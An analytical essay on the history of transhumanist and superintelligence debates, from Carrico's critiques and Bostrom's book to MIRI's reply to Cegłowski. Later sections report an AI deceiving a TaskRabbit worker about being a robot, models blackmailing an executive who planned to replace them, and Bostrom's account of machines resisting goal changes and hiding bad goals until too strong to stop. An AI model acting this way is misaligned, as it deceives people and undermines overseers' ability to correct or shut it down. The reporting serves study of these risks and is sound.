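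Carrico supported this with a dilemma. If Anissimov only meant better healthcare, software and manufacturing, almost everyone agreed with him and nobody needed a movement. If he meant something quite different, he could not borrow the credibility of medicine and engineering. The dilemma overlooks that a person might want ordinary research directed at a target that ordinary institutions neglect. Anissimov had named one. He wanted scientists to uncover the mechanisms of ageing and counteract them faster than they cause damage, and he pointed to the SENS Foundation, a small charity that paid for such work. Funding research on ageing instead of cancer is a specific choice, which may turn out well or badly.

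### Why he would not debate timelines

Carrico's opponents kept asking him how likely these technologies were and when they might come. In April 2009 he explained on Amor Mundi why he would not answer. Transhumanists had "not earned the right" to a technical discussion, he wrote, because scientists outside their circle did not take their leading figures seriously on these subjects, as anyone could see by looking up how often researchers cited them. He argued that people who make extraordinary claims have to persuade sceptics in terms the sceptics accept, and that debating transhumanists on their own terms would give them credibility they had not earned.

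Carrico also denied that the disagreement was about predictions. People can sensibly debate how to land a rocket on the Moon or cure polio, but he thought a wish to escape error, weakness and death was a different kind of subject, one for scholars of literature, psychology and culture to study.

This policy has some merit, because two people who argue over whether superintelligence will arrive in 2030 or 2060 both accept that it will arrive, and listeners may come to believe it too. Nordmann had just made a similar complaint about how the "if" disappears from speculative ethics. But Carrico did not keep to his policy. In *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)* (2007), on Amor Mundi, Anissimov pressed him on whether he accepted that Drexler's molecular manufacturing was possible. Carrico said that it was logically possible and asked, "So what?", since countless other things are too.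 The following month he wrote that he would not discuss whether or when superintelligence might come until its advocates could say what "intelligent" meant. Yet in the same reply he judged two proposed routes to advanced AI "sufficiently close to zero probability" that comparing them was a waste of time.

That is a confident forecast, and his argument depended on it. Calling talk of superintelligence a distraction from real problems assumes that superintelligence is not itself a real problem.

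Carrico had one answer that did not depend on how likely the technologies were. In a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism*, he supposed that something like longevity medicine or machine intelligence did eventually arrive. He was "absolutely certain" that it would come through many small struggles over funding, safety and access, and that futurists' arguments from years before would not make those struggles clearer to anyone. This is a better argument than the appeal to near-zero probability, but it is still an empirical claim and could be false.

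### What the transhumanists answered

Under Carrico's September 2007 post, an anonymous commenter asked whether he had offered any criticism of the predictions that was "about the world itself" rather than the people who believed them. The commenter wanted to know why a belief was false, and saw no use in showing that it would be dangerous if it were false. The commenter also thought that some political problems might have technical solutions and others might not, so one had to look at each case.

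Anissimov answered the charge of empty signalling by explaining how each aim might be reached. He defined superintelligence as a being "smarter than humans in every domain" and thought it could take decades or longer. Superabundance would come from programmable machines that copied themselves using cheap energy and materials. He did not guarantee that anyone then alive would see these things, but asked, "why not try?" Carrico noticed that Anissimov had also called them "seemingly inevitable" if civilisation kept progressing, which is an odd description of a project that needs volunteers. Anissimov did recognise the problem of passivity. By 2010 he was media director of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with AI, and was publicly scolding transhumanists who sat waiting for technology to solve everything, according to Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture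 crowd* (2010).

In October 2007 Carrico posted a summary of his views. The most careful reply came from a commenter on Amor Mundi called "Utilitarian", who restated them as ten points and agreed with a surprising number. Utilitarian accepted that nobody was likely ever to achieve literal immortality or an end to all scarcity, that enthusiasts for Drexler's nanotechnology underrated politics, and that many transhumanists gave too little weight to the doubts of mainstream scientists. Utilitarian also agreed that some transhumanists had for years made extreme claims about how soon they could build world-changing machines. One AI developer, Ben Goertzel, had estimated that about $5 million would be enough to bring about the Singularity, the point at which self-improving machines transform the world. Utilitarian called such statements ridiculous.

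Utilitarian acknowledged real resemblances to religion but refused to take the comparison further. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same reasons, Utilitarian argued, though only antibiotics work, and one could make similar comparisons with environmentalism or socialism. "Analysis of substance seems unavoidable," Utilitarian wrote, adding that the case for advanced AI was far better supported than the claims of any religion.

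Another regular commenter objected that nobody inside the movement could analyse the substance impartially, because it was a cult with an infallible leader. Utilitarian asked which leader he meant, since Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the others criticised one another and their abler followers did not treat any of them as infallible. The same opponent recalled a member of a transhumanist mailing list who had apparently believed that he "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI at home, and put the chance that this was true at zero. Utilitarian agreed about the lone amateur but gave better odds to a serious, well-staffed project. Asking for numbers had at least helped the two of them find where they disagreed.

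They also argued about what to do when the odds are poor. The opponent quoted Bertrand Russell, who said that when a mistake would be disastrous, one should act only on what is probably true. Russell's example was burning heretics. Utilitarian replied that this rule would stop almost anyone from taking part in politics, since the chance that one person's efforts will change a policy is much nearer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. Because Russell's rule is about disastrous mistakes, it is a sound objection to violence or emergency powers justified by speculation about AI, but a weak one to paying a few researchers to study the subject. Utilitarian admitted, though, that even this money could otherwise have saved lives through cheap treatments in poor countries.

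The opponent also suspected that really clever people had better things to do than examine such questions. Utilitarian answered that those things were better for the people themselves, but not necessarily for society. One example was the search for dangerous asteroids, which got substantial money only once people were surer of the danger than they needed to be. Utilitarian hoped that published research on AI would encourage future corporate or military projects to take safety seriously, and offered to help pay for a professional survey of what AI researchers expected. Carrico showed no interest in such a survey, which would have been a more direct test than citation counts of his claim that scientists dismissed these ideas.

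Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Carrico in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) that superlative talk was nonsensical and harmful, but denied that transhumanism needed it. He readily called the movement's appeal religious. He thought religious movements last because they move people who would otherwise do nothing, and he expected something like transhumanism to outlive any creed of "eloquent moderation". If he was right, Carrico's criticism explained why the ideas spread but did nothing to stop them.

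### Conservative critics and the charge of religion

Carrico criticised transhumanism from the left, while the magazine The New Atlantis criticised it from the right on a blog called Futurisms. The blog's writers doubted many of transhumanism's promises and thought the world would be a bad one if those promises came true.

A blogger on The New Atlantis quoted a Carrico polemic with delight, calling it "pretty much spot-on", but advised him to stop calling his opponents "Robot Cultists". The blogger thought the comparison with a cult was mostly wrong and that the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as his targets. The blogger also believed that transhumanists cared more about improving the body than about robots and AI. A commenter disagreed, saying that most online transhumanists were counting on a smarter-than-human machine to deliver everything else, and that without AI "the party is over".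 The commenter's description fits the years since much better than the blogger's.

Despite this praise, Carrico thought conservatives who defended "natural" humanity were the mirror image of transhumanists, because each side claimed the authority to decide what a good human body was. In his 2013 essay he added that such conservatives tend to accept futurists' boasts at face value to be horrified by them. Vinsel later called this critical hype.

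Anissimov used against The New Atlantis the same argument that Carrico had been using against him. He suggested that the leading opponents of transhumanism were religious, and wanted the same immortality as he did but expected to get it by magic. The magazine's blogger replied, "To label an argument 'religious' or 'irreligious' does not amount to a refutation," and added that exposing the beliefs behind an argument doesn't refute it either. Anissimov conceded that his post was not a refutation, but he still thought that people's religion shapes their ethics even when they don't mention it. The blogger also said that transhumanists' own arguments rested largely on "faith and fantasy". That is the same kind of accusation unless someone shows where the arguments fail.

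Yudkowsky joined in with a challenge to name one conservative paper that dealt with "advanced" transhumanist writing, in which he included his own. The blogger named several by the political scientist Charles Rubin, one of which replied to an essay by Bostrom. The New Atlantis reported that Anissimov later credited the blog, and one of Rubin's essays in particular, with helping him see a serious problem in transhumanist thinking. There is no record of Carrico's years of insults having a similar effect.

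### When the origin of a claim counts as evidence

The New Atlantis described a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is a poor source for chemistry, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

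The source of a claim does matter when people have only the source's word for it. If 100 of 1,000 possible dangers are real, a listener who has heard no warnings should give each one a 10 per cent chance of being real. A campaign group that lives on donations might warn about 90 of the real dangers and 720 of the 900 imaginary ones. Only 90 of its 810 warnings would be right, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 11. A more careful group might also warn about 90 of the real dangers but raise only 90 false alarms. Half its warnings would be right, so hearing one should raise the estimate to 50 per cent.

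The two groups are equally good at spotting real dangers. They differ only in how often they warn when there is nothing to fear (80 per cent of the time for the first group and 10 per cent for the second). A rhetorical critic who shows that a group gains money, status or companionship from sounding the alarm gives us reason to think it would do so even if there were no danger.

The same arithmetic limits what a critic can achieve by questioning a source's motives. If a source would issue its warning whether or not the danger were real, the listener should ignore the warning and keep the original estimate of 10 per cent. The warning would justify a lower estimate only if the source were less likely to issue it when the danger was real, which is rare. Carrico gave good reasons to discount what enthusiasts said about their own prospects. Those reasons could not show that the prospects themselves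 were negligible, though he wrote as if they had.

His point about small circles is stronger. If two careful groups investigate separately and both issue a warning, a listener's confidence in it should rise from 10 per cent to 50 after the first and to 90 after the second. It should stay at 50 if the second group is only repeating the first. Transhumanists in those years read and cited one another constantly, so a list of their prominent believers was much weaker evidence than its length suggested.

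Carrico's appeal to citation records treats the silence of mainstream scientists as a form of testimony. The weight of that silence depends on how often they would have cited the work if it had been right. In 2009 a young researcher had little to gain by publishing on machines that might be decades away, so the silence was only weak evidence against the claims.

An argument differs from testimony because the listener can inspect it. A reader who checks each line of a known liar's geometry proof and finds no mistake should accept the theorem. The anonymous commenter of 2007 was asking for this kind of checking, and Carrico was wrong to refuse it. In practice, though, argument and testimony are hard to separate. The argument for superintelligence relied on premises that nobody could check at the time, such as how quickly a machine could improve its own design. Readers who found those premises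 plausible were partly trusting the judgement of the people who proposed them, and to that extent those people's motives were a fair subject.

### Richard Jones and Giulio Prisco

Jones, a physicist, had taken the opposite approach and written detailed technical criticism, first of Drexler's nanotechnology and later of mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. He never thought the problems were purely technical. In remarks quoted in Amor Mundi (2007), he had already blamed the attachment to molecular manufacturing on "the coupling of group-think and wishful thinking". He also complained that transhumanists had too little imagination because they could picture only one future. But for years he focused mostly on the physics.

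In 2015, Jones wrote in Soft Machines' *Does transhumanism matter?*, "I fear that my critique hasn't achieved much purchase." Even scientists who shared his doubts about transhumanism tended to regard it as harmless enthusiasm that was good for the image of science. So Jones took up a part of Carrico's case that did not depend on whether any particular machine would work. Transhumanists, like many politicians and executives, talk about technology as a single force that advances by itself. Jones thought this did practical damage because people see how fast computing has improved, assume that medicine and clean energy are improving just as fast, and neglect to pay for research that is in fact going slowly. Jones himself added that one could call transhumanism the state religion of California's technology elite, since it served to justify their existing power.

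Jones accepted only part of Carrico's argument. Carrico doubted that one could speak of progress without saying whose, whereas Jones thought life had improved for billions of people, including himself. Jones also acknowledged the objection that technology had changed enormously in recent years and that a sceptic could easily seem unaware of this. A reader complained that the movement was too varied to criticise as a whole, and that careful thinkers like Bostrom had little in common with a populariser like Kurzweil. Jones replied that he could not recall many prominent transhumanists repudiating Kurzweil, and that clever people have often been badly wrong about large questions.

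Carrico was delighted, and in Amor Mundi's *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms* (2015) he called his approach and Jones's complementary. He wrote that much of the appeal of these ideas had never come from their technical claims, so exposing technical faults would not be enough to dispel it. This position is more modest than his 2009 one, and more convincing because it leaves a role for technical criticism.

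Jones announced *Against Transhumanism*, a free book of his essays, in *Transhumanism*. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist and former manager in European science centres, reviewed it within weeks. In *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones*, Prisco (2016) described the political chapter as "Carrico minus insults" and expected the lack of insults to make it more influential than the original. He was fond of Carrico's blog, including the insults, and remembered Carrico as a former transhumanist.

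Prisco disputed two of the charges. Jones had accused transhumanists of believing that technology follows a fixed course whatever people choose. Prisco (2015) had already dismissed this charge as a "tired old strawman" in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*. He now wrote that transhumanists make plans, and that when they say something "will" happen, they mean that they intend to do it. This was no doubt true of Prisco, but it is hard to reconcile with Anissimov's "seemingly inevitable" or Kurzweil's habit of attaching dates to his predictions.

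Jones had also warned that radical ideas such as mind uploading could distort scientific priorities, for example by drawing money away from experiments on dementia and into computer models of the brain. Prisco preferred the word "influence", arguing that every opinion about research influences priorities and that citizens who press for what they want are practising democracy. He was right that lobbying for an unusual goal is legitimate, but lobbyists who exaggerate what the money will achieve mislead the people who allocate it. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain could be built within ten years, and the European Union later chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research grants. The project ended in 2023 without producing such a brain. Whether Markram influenced priorities or distorted them depends on how reasonable his forecast was when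 he made it, and only a technical critic could have judged that.

Prisco and Jones hardly disagreed about timing. Jones had written that nobody now alive would have their mind uploaded, and Prisco accepted this. He told fellow transhumanists that superintelligent AI, among other things, was not "arriving anytime soon" and that they should find ways to cope. His own way of coping was an openly religious hope that future people would use "time magic" to resurrect the dead, a very clear example of what Carrico had been describing. Yet Prisco's forecasts were as sober as those of the physicist he was reviewing, so his religious longings evidently had not led him to make bad predictions about engineering.

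### The three aims in late 2026

Carrico wrote in August 2009 that the three aims were not, strictly speaking, "achievable." His claim has held so far for superabundance, since nobody has built Anissimov's self-copying machines or Drexler's assemblers. Hobbyists' 3D printers can make many of their own plastic parts, but somebody still has to buy the motors and circuit boards and assemble the printer.

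Superlongevity has not arrived either, though serious scientists now work on the problem, as Anissimov wanted. In July 2009, a month before Carrico's post, three American laboratories reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice, even when treatment began at an age roughly equivalent to 60 in humans. Altos Labs, a company that studies how to rejuvenate cells, started in 2022 with $3 billion. Nobody has yet shown that a drug can slow ageing enough to lengthen the lives of healthy people. The longest life on record is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 aged 122.

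Carrico was badly wrong about AI. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do not meet Anissimov's definition of superintelligence, because they still do plenty of professional work worse than people, but a probability close to zero is no longer a serious estimate. In 2013 Carrico wrote that faster chips would no more produce a superintelligence than a growing pile of abacuses would. The progress since then also took new methods and vast amounts of text, but greater computing power was a large part of what made those methods work. Jones's 2007 remark that human-level AI would need breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict has aged better, because it counted against confident sceptics as well as confident believers.

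Carrico's political claims have a mixed record. In 2009 he could say that the leading transhumanists had no serious grant money and no standing in science. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a lecture he had given at Oxford on how to deal with AI's success, along with a short story about a "positive singularity" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*). Some of the richest companies in the world now use language that Carrico had treated as the mark of a fringe group. He had said that such language would suit the powerful, and other critics revived the charge in 2023 under the acronym TESCREAL. But he was wrong to say that the talk had no effect on what anyone did, because some of the people who took it seriously went on to build AI systems.

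His prediction about small struggles was half right. Much of the politics of AI in 2026 concerns jobs, electricity, children's safety and other matters that few futurists discussed in 2007. But governments and companies also argue about whether developers can keep control of their most capable systems, a question futurists had discussed at length. The leading developers now test their models for deception before releasing them, much as Utilitarian had hoped. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the early writing and how much to developers seeing their models misbehave.

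## How superintelligence moved from mailing lists to a bestselling book

Much of that early writing builds on a few pages by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Good gave talks on thinking machines in October 1962 and January 1963, as flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* notes, and developed them into *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper introduced the "intelligence explosion", which Good expected to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine", his name for a superintelligence, would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

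Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations, including the one on Gizmodo, often stop just before this condition. He began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "extinction" was a better word than "survival", though he left the rest of the argument unchanged. He had also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000. His argument doesn't depend on that forecast, which proved wrong.

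Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea a deadline and a more memorable name. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly thereafter, the human era will be ended". He called the event the Singularity, a word physicists use for a point where their equations break down, because he thought nobody living before it could foresee what came after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The 2030 limit has not passed, but the thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was impressive but well short of superhuman.

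### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The Extropians were the first to build a movement around such ideas. They gathered in California from 1988 around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*. On their mailing list, which started in 1991, they discussed life extension, digital money, private law and thinking machines. Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky all posted to it in the 1990s. Few people read the list, but several of those who did later founded or worked at the institutions that made superintelligence a respectable subject.

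In 1996, aged about seventeen, Yudkowsky published an online manifesto urging people to bring on the Singularity as fast as they could. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made money in the internet boom and funded its early work. The institute's aim was to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky assumed at first that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what was right. Over the next few years he came to believe that it would keep whatever goals its makers had given it, including mistaken ones, and the institute turned from building the machine to making it safe.

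In 2001 he also started a mailing list called SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of his scale for ranking ideas about the future by how much they startled people. Everyday technology was at level zero and the Singularity at level four. Subscribers were supposed to be past shock already. That let them discuss details that would have been lost in a general argument, but it also kept away the people most likely to tell them they were wrong. Those who posted there included Ben Goertzel, who had put the price of the Singularity at about $5 million, and Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand.

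Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, became the institute's largest donor. He gave it more than $1.6 million in the decade after 2005 and sponsored its annual Singularity Summit. In 2010 Legg and the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, who were starting an AI company called DeepMind, spoke at the summit and used it to meet him. Thiel's fund invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. A charity that warned about superintelligence had thus helped find the first major investor for a company that wanted to build it. Thiel later turned against the people he had funded. In lectures in 2025 he named Yudkowsky as the kind of person who might be the Antichrist, for wanting to stop science.

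### From posts to journal papers

In 2005 Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and lecturing about computers. Sandberg joined Bostrom there. The institute sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, a blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for two years, and in 2009 those posts became the founding texts of a new forum, LessWrong. The network that grew around it, known as the rationalist community, is concerned with reasoning well and with the danger of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, read Yudkowsky's posts and became another large donor.

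The argument took a more academic form as it moved into new settings. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk appeared in a journal that transhumanists had founded. In 2008 Yudkowsky had a chapter on AI in an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, and in 2012 Bostrom published a paper on the motives of intelligent machines in *Minds and Machines*, an ordinary philosophy journal. In 2013 Yudkowsky opened a long technical report with Good's paragraph and asked how much more intelligent a mind would become by using its intelligence to improve itself. He called this an open problem, which was much more tentative than the tone of 1996. The Singularity Institute also took a plainer name that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Gillis, reviewing *Superintelligence*, observed that academics no longer disregarded the subject as they once had.

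Writing academic papers made authors define their terms and answer objections, but it could not give them evidence about machines that did not exist. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A peer reviewer can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but most of the disagreement in this field was about the premises.

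### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and reached the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one of his aims was to draw attention to how important it would be if AI research achieved its original ambition. The central argument of the book has six steps:

1. Machines can in principle become as intelligent as people, because the brain is a physical system. The experts Bostrom surveyed gave this an even chance of happening by about 2040.
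2. A machine at that level could soon go far beyond it by working on its own improvement.
3. Great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, to resist changes to the goal and to acquire resources.
5. It is hard to state a goal that is safe for such a machine to pursue without limit. Testing may not reveal a mistake, since a machine with the wrong goal would do best to behave well until it was too strong to stop.
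6. If one machine gets far ahead of everyone else, nobody can correct it afterwards. Extinction is therefore a likely outcome unless somebody solves the control problem first.

How fast the machine improves matters a great deal to this argument. Bostrom defined the speed of improvement as the effort and skill going into the work divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Suppose a machine does its own research, so that its effort grows with its intelligence, and it doubles its ability in the first six months. If progress never gets harder, it keeps doubling and is about a thousand times as capable after five years. If progress gets harder in step with the machine's intelligence, the two cancel out, so it adds the same amount every six months and is eleven times as capable after five years. If the difficulty rises faster than that, improvement slows down. Bostrom gave reasons to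 think that the difficulty would be low around the human level, but he had no measurements. If improvement is slow, the argument about goals still holds, but people would have more chances to notice and fix a mistake.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the book's most striking passages. He opens with a fable about sparrows who set out to raise an owl as a servant before they know how to tame one. He imagines nanofactories, an idea borrowed from Drexler, producing nerve gas from every square metre of the globe, which makes the takeover easier to picture and so easier to believe. He also compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, an image quoted in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. The book is full of qualifications, and Bostrom warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, but far more people repeated the bomb comparison than that warning.

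Some critics attacked claims Bostrom had not made. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* pointed out, in reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that Bostrom never said a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build or would be omnipotent. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objected that software built to optimise something would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument domination is only a means to some other purpose, such as making paperclips. Grba's complaint that Bostrom treats the possibility of superintelligence as obvious is stronger, because Bostrom's chapter on how people might build it mostly lists candidate routes.

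### Famous names and new money

The first celebrity warning came out in April 2014, before Bostrom's book, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article that began by mentioning *Transcendence*, a new Johnny Depp film about an uploaded mind. The article drew a great deal of attention, according to a chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In August Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that its developers were "summoning the demon". In December, in an interview about the new software that helped him speak, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence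 "could spell the end of the human race".

Bostrom's six conditional steps had become a single unconditional sentence. The agreement among famous people was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had not reached the same conclusion independently. Musk had been reading Bostrom, and Tegmark had just founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others.

Russell's support counted for more, because he had co-written the standard textbook on AI and could explain the problem without talk of demons. He wrote in 2014 that if a system is told to optimise something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the rest to extreme values. A driverless car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, with no mention of comfort or the law, would drive through red lights at top speed. This can happen even if the machine is quite unintelligent and has no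 wish to survive or rule.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute gathered about eighty people in Puerto Rico for a meeting closed to journalists. Researchers from universities and companies met with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk. The meeting produced a mild open letter that called for research on making AI robust and beneficial and did not mention extinction. CNET nevertheless reported that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". A few days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won grants, which suggests that many academics were willing to work on the subject once funding was available.

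Many researchers remained unimpressed. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked eminent AI researchers when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and a quarter said never. Etzioni took this to mean that experts saw no threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not addressed the book's explanation of why a superintelligent machine might do harm, which they said was what made it influential. They were right that predicting a date doesn't answer that argument. The experts were also right not to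 choose the next ten years, which ended in September 2026 without a machine that meets Bostrom's definition.

Early in 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's book. In May he wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. That December the two of them and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from donors including Musk and Thiel.

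Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of these circles, told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that all the leading AI companies came directly out of them, and that without their ideologies we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI now. The first claim is well supported for DeepMind and OpenAI, but the second is much harder to establish. AI researchers had been aiming at human-level machines since the 1950s, and the advance in neural networks that started the present boom came in 2012 from a university group in Toronto with no Extropian past. The ideas probably had more influence on who founded the companies, and how soon, than on whether anyone would have tried to build AGI.

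### How a community became an academic field

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) describes it as the paper that turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. Its main example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because it hadn't been programmed to avoid doing so, or might switch off its camera if it was rewarded for seeing no mess. A machine-learning student could work on such problems for a doctorate without an opinion about the Singularity.

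In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how the community behind this work sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on the community's forums. Much of the community's money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members also hold that the far future matters enormously, a view called longtermism.

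The lead researcher, Shazeda Ahmed, told Hendrix that the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was paying for the community's rapid expansion. Some professors took his foundation's money to get out of a term's teaching and never asked what the money was meant to advance. Ahmed wondered at the time what the study would be worth if the community dissolved a year later. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt that November and his foundation closed, but the community kept growing. It clearly didn't depend on him alone, though other rich donors continued to fund it.

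This research is good evidence about how the belief spreads. It can show that the same people write the forum posts, judge the prizes and advise the students, so their views are not independent. That doesn't show the belief is false, since cancer research also has prizes, jargon and career advice. The research also can't show that AI safety is unusually insular, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth. *Mind the Gap!*, which mapped more than 6,000 papers, found that AI safety researchers mostly work with each other, and so do the AI ethics researchers who often criticise them.

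*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines the AI safety community's reliance on trust and reputation. It proposes written rules, such as publishing research materials and the results of attempts to make a system fail, so that outsiders can check the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers escaped the baggage of academia but may also have lost some of its strengths.

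### Maciej Cegłowski's talk

On 29 October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, gave a funny talk in Zagreb about why clever people believed these ideas about superintelligence. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asked his audience to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and explain that a UFO is about to arrive. A listener can take the "inside" view and weigh their arguments, or take the "outside" view and conclude from the robes and the remote compound that this is a cult, however good the arguments sound. Cegłowski gave eleven arguments of each kind, and so did the technical work that Carrico had refused to do. Cory Doctorow recommended the talk on Boing Boing (2016) and called superintelligence a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea". MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski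 on superintelligence* (2017) answered all twenty-two points.

Several of the inside arguments were about whether intelligence brings power. Cegłowski said that Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. He argued that a program on a server would have even less to work with, since it could only talk. MIRI replied that people are much easier to persuade than cats, because they act on reasons and can be hired. A program that needed a cat in a carrier could pay someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. In 2023 OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-4, with a researcher's help, got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. AI systems now use computers, write to people and spend money as part of ordinary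 office work, so the lack of a body is not much of a safeguard.

Cegłowski also doubted that a machine could learn quickly. He argued that children take years to learn and that an AI would have only humans to learn from, at human speed. MIRI compared a doctor who sees 100,000 patients in a twenty-year career with Britain's National Health Service, which sees about that many in 3.6 hours. A system trained on one year of the service's records would have some fifty thousand years of experience. MIRI weakened its case slightly by saying that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had probably played about as many training games as its human opponent, when it had played millions. But it had played them within a couple of years, and in October 2017 a new version learned the game from nothing in three days and beat the old one by 100 games to none. Cegłowski's objection no longer holds, since developers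 now train language models on much of the written record in months.

Cegłowski was more perceptive about where progress was coming from. He attributed the successes of 2016 to pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which is a fair description of how companies built the systems of the next several years. But he wrongly concluded that such networks left nothing for a machine to improve, just as no surgeon can operate on the part of the brain that is good at surgery. MIRI answered that a program, unlike a surgeon, can edit a copy of itself. In late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, including research on its own successors. MIRI had listed five beliefs that would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if they turned out to be false. One, which nobody has yet shown to be true, was that self-improvement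 could double a machine's abilities in something closer to weeks than years.

The evidence on motives is more mixed. Cegłowski said the smartest person he knew was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. He thought a complex mind would probably have complex desires, so a paperclip machine might prefer to write poems about paperclips. MIRI replied that a complicated company can still pursue a single number, and that nobody makes money from a lazy machine. Today's systems partly support both views. They learned from human writing and can discuss the ethics of paperclips, which is closer to Cegłowski's picture than to Bostrom's. But their developers also train them to finish tasks, and this can override their scruples. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. The worst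 models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use, but it does count against the hope that a clever machine won't bother to pursue its goals.

One of his inside arguments was that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they could hardly give a machine perfect and permanent values. This supports the other side, because if software is always full of mistakes, people have more reason to fear powerful software. MIRI shared his doubt and said it was a reason to design machines with limited tasks that people can correct.

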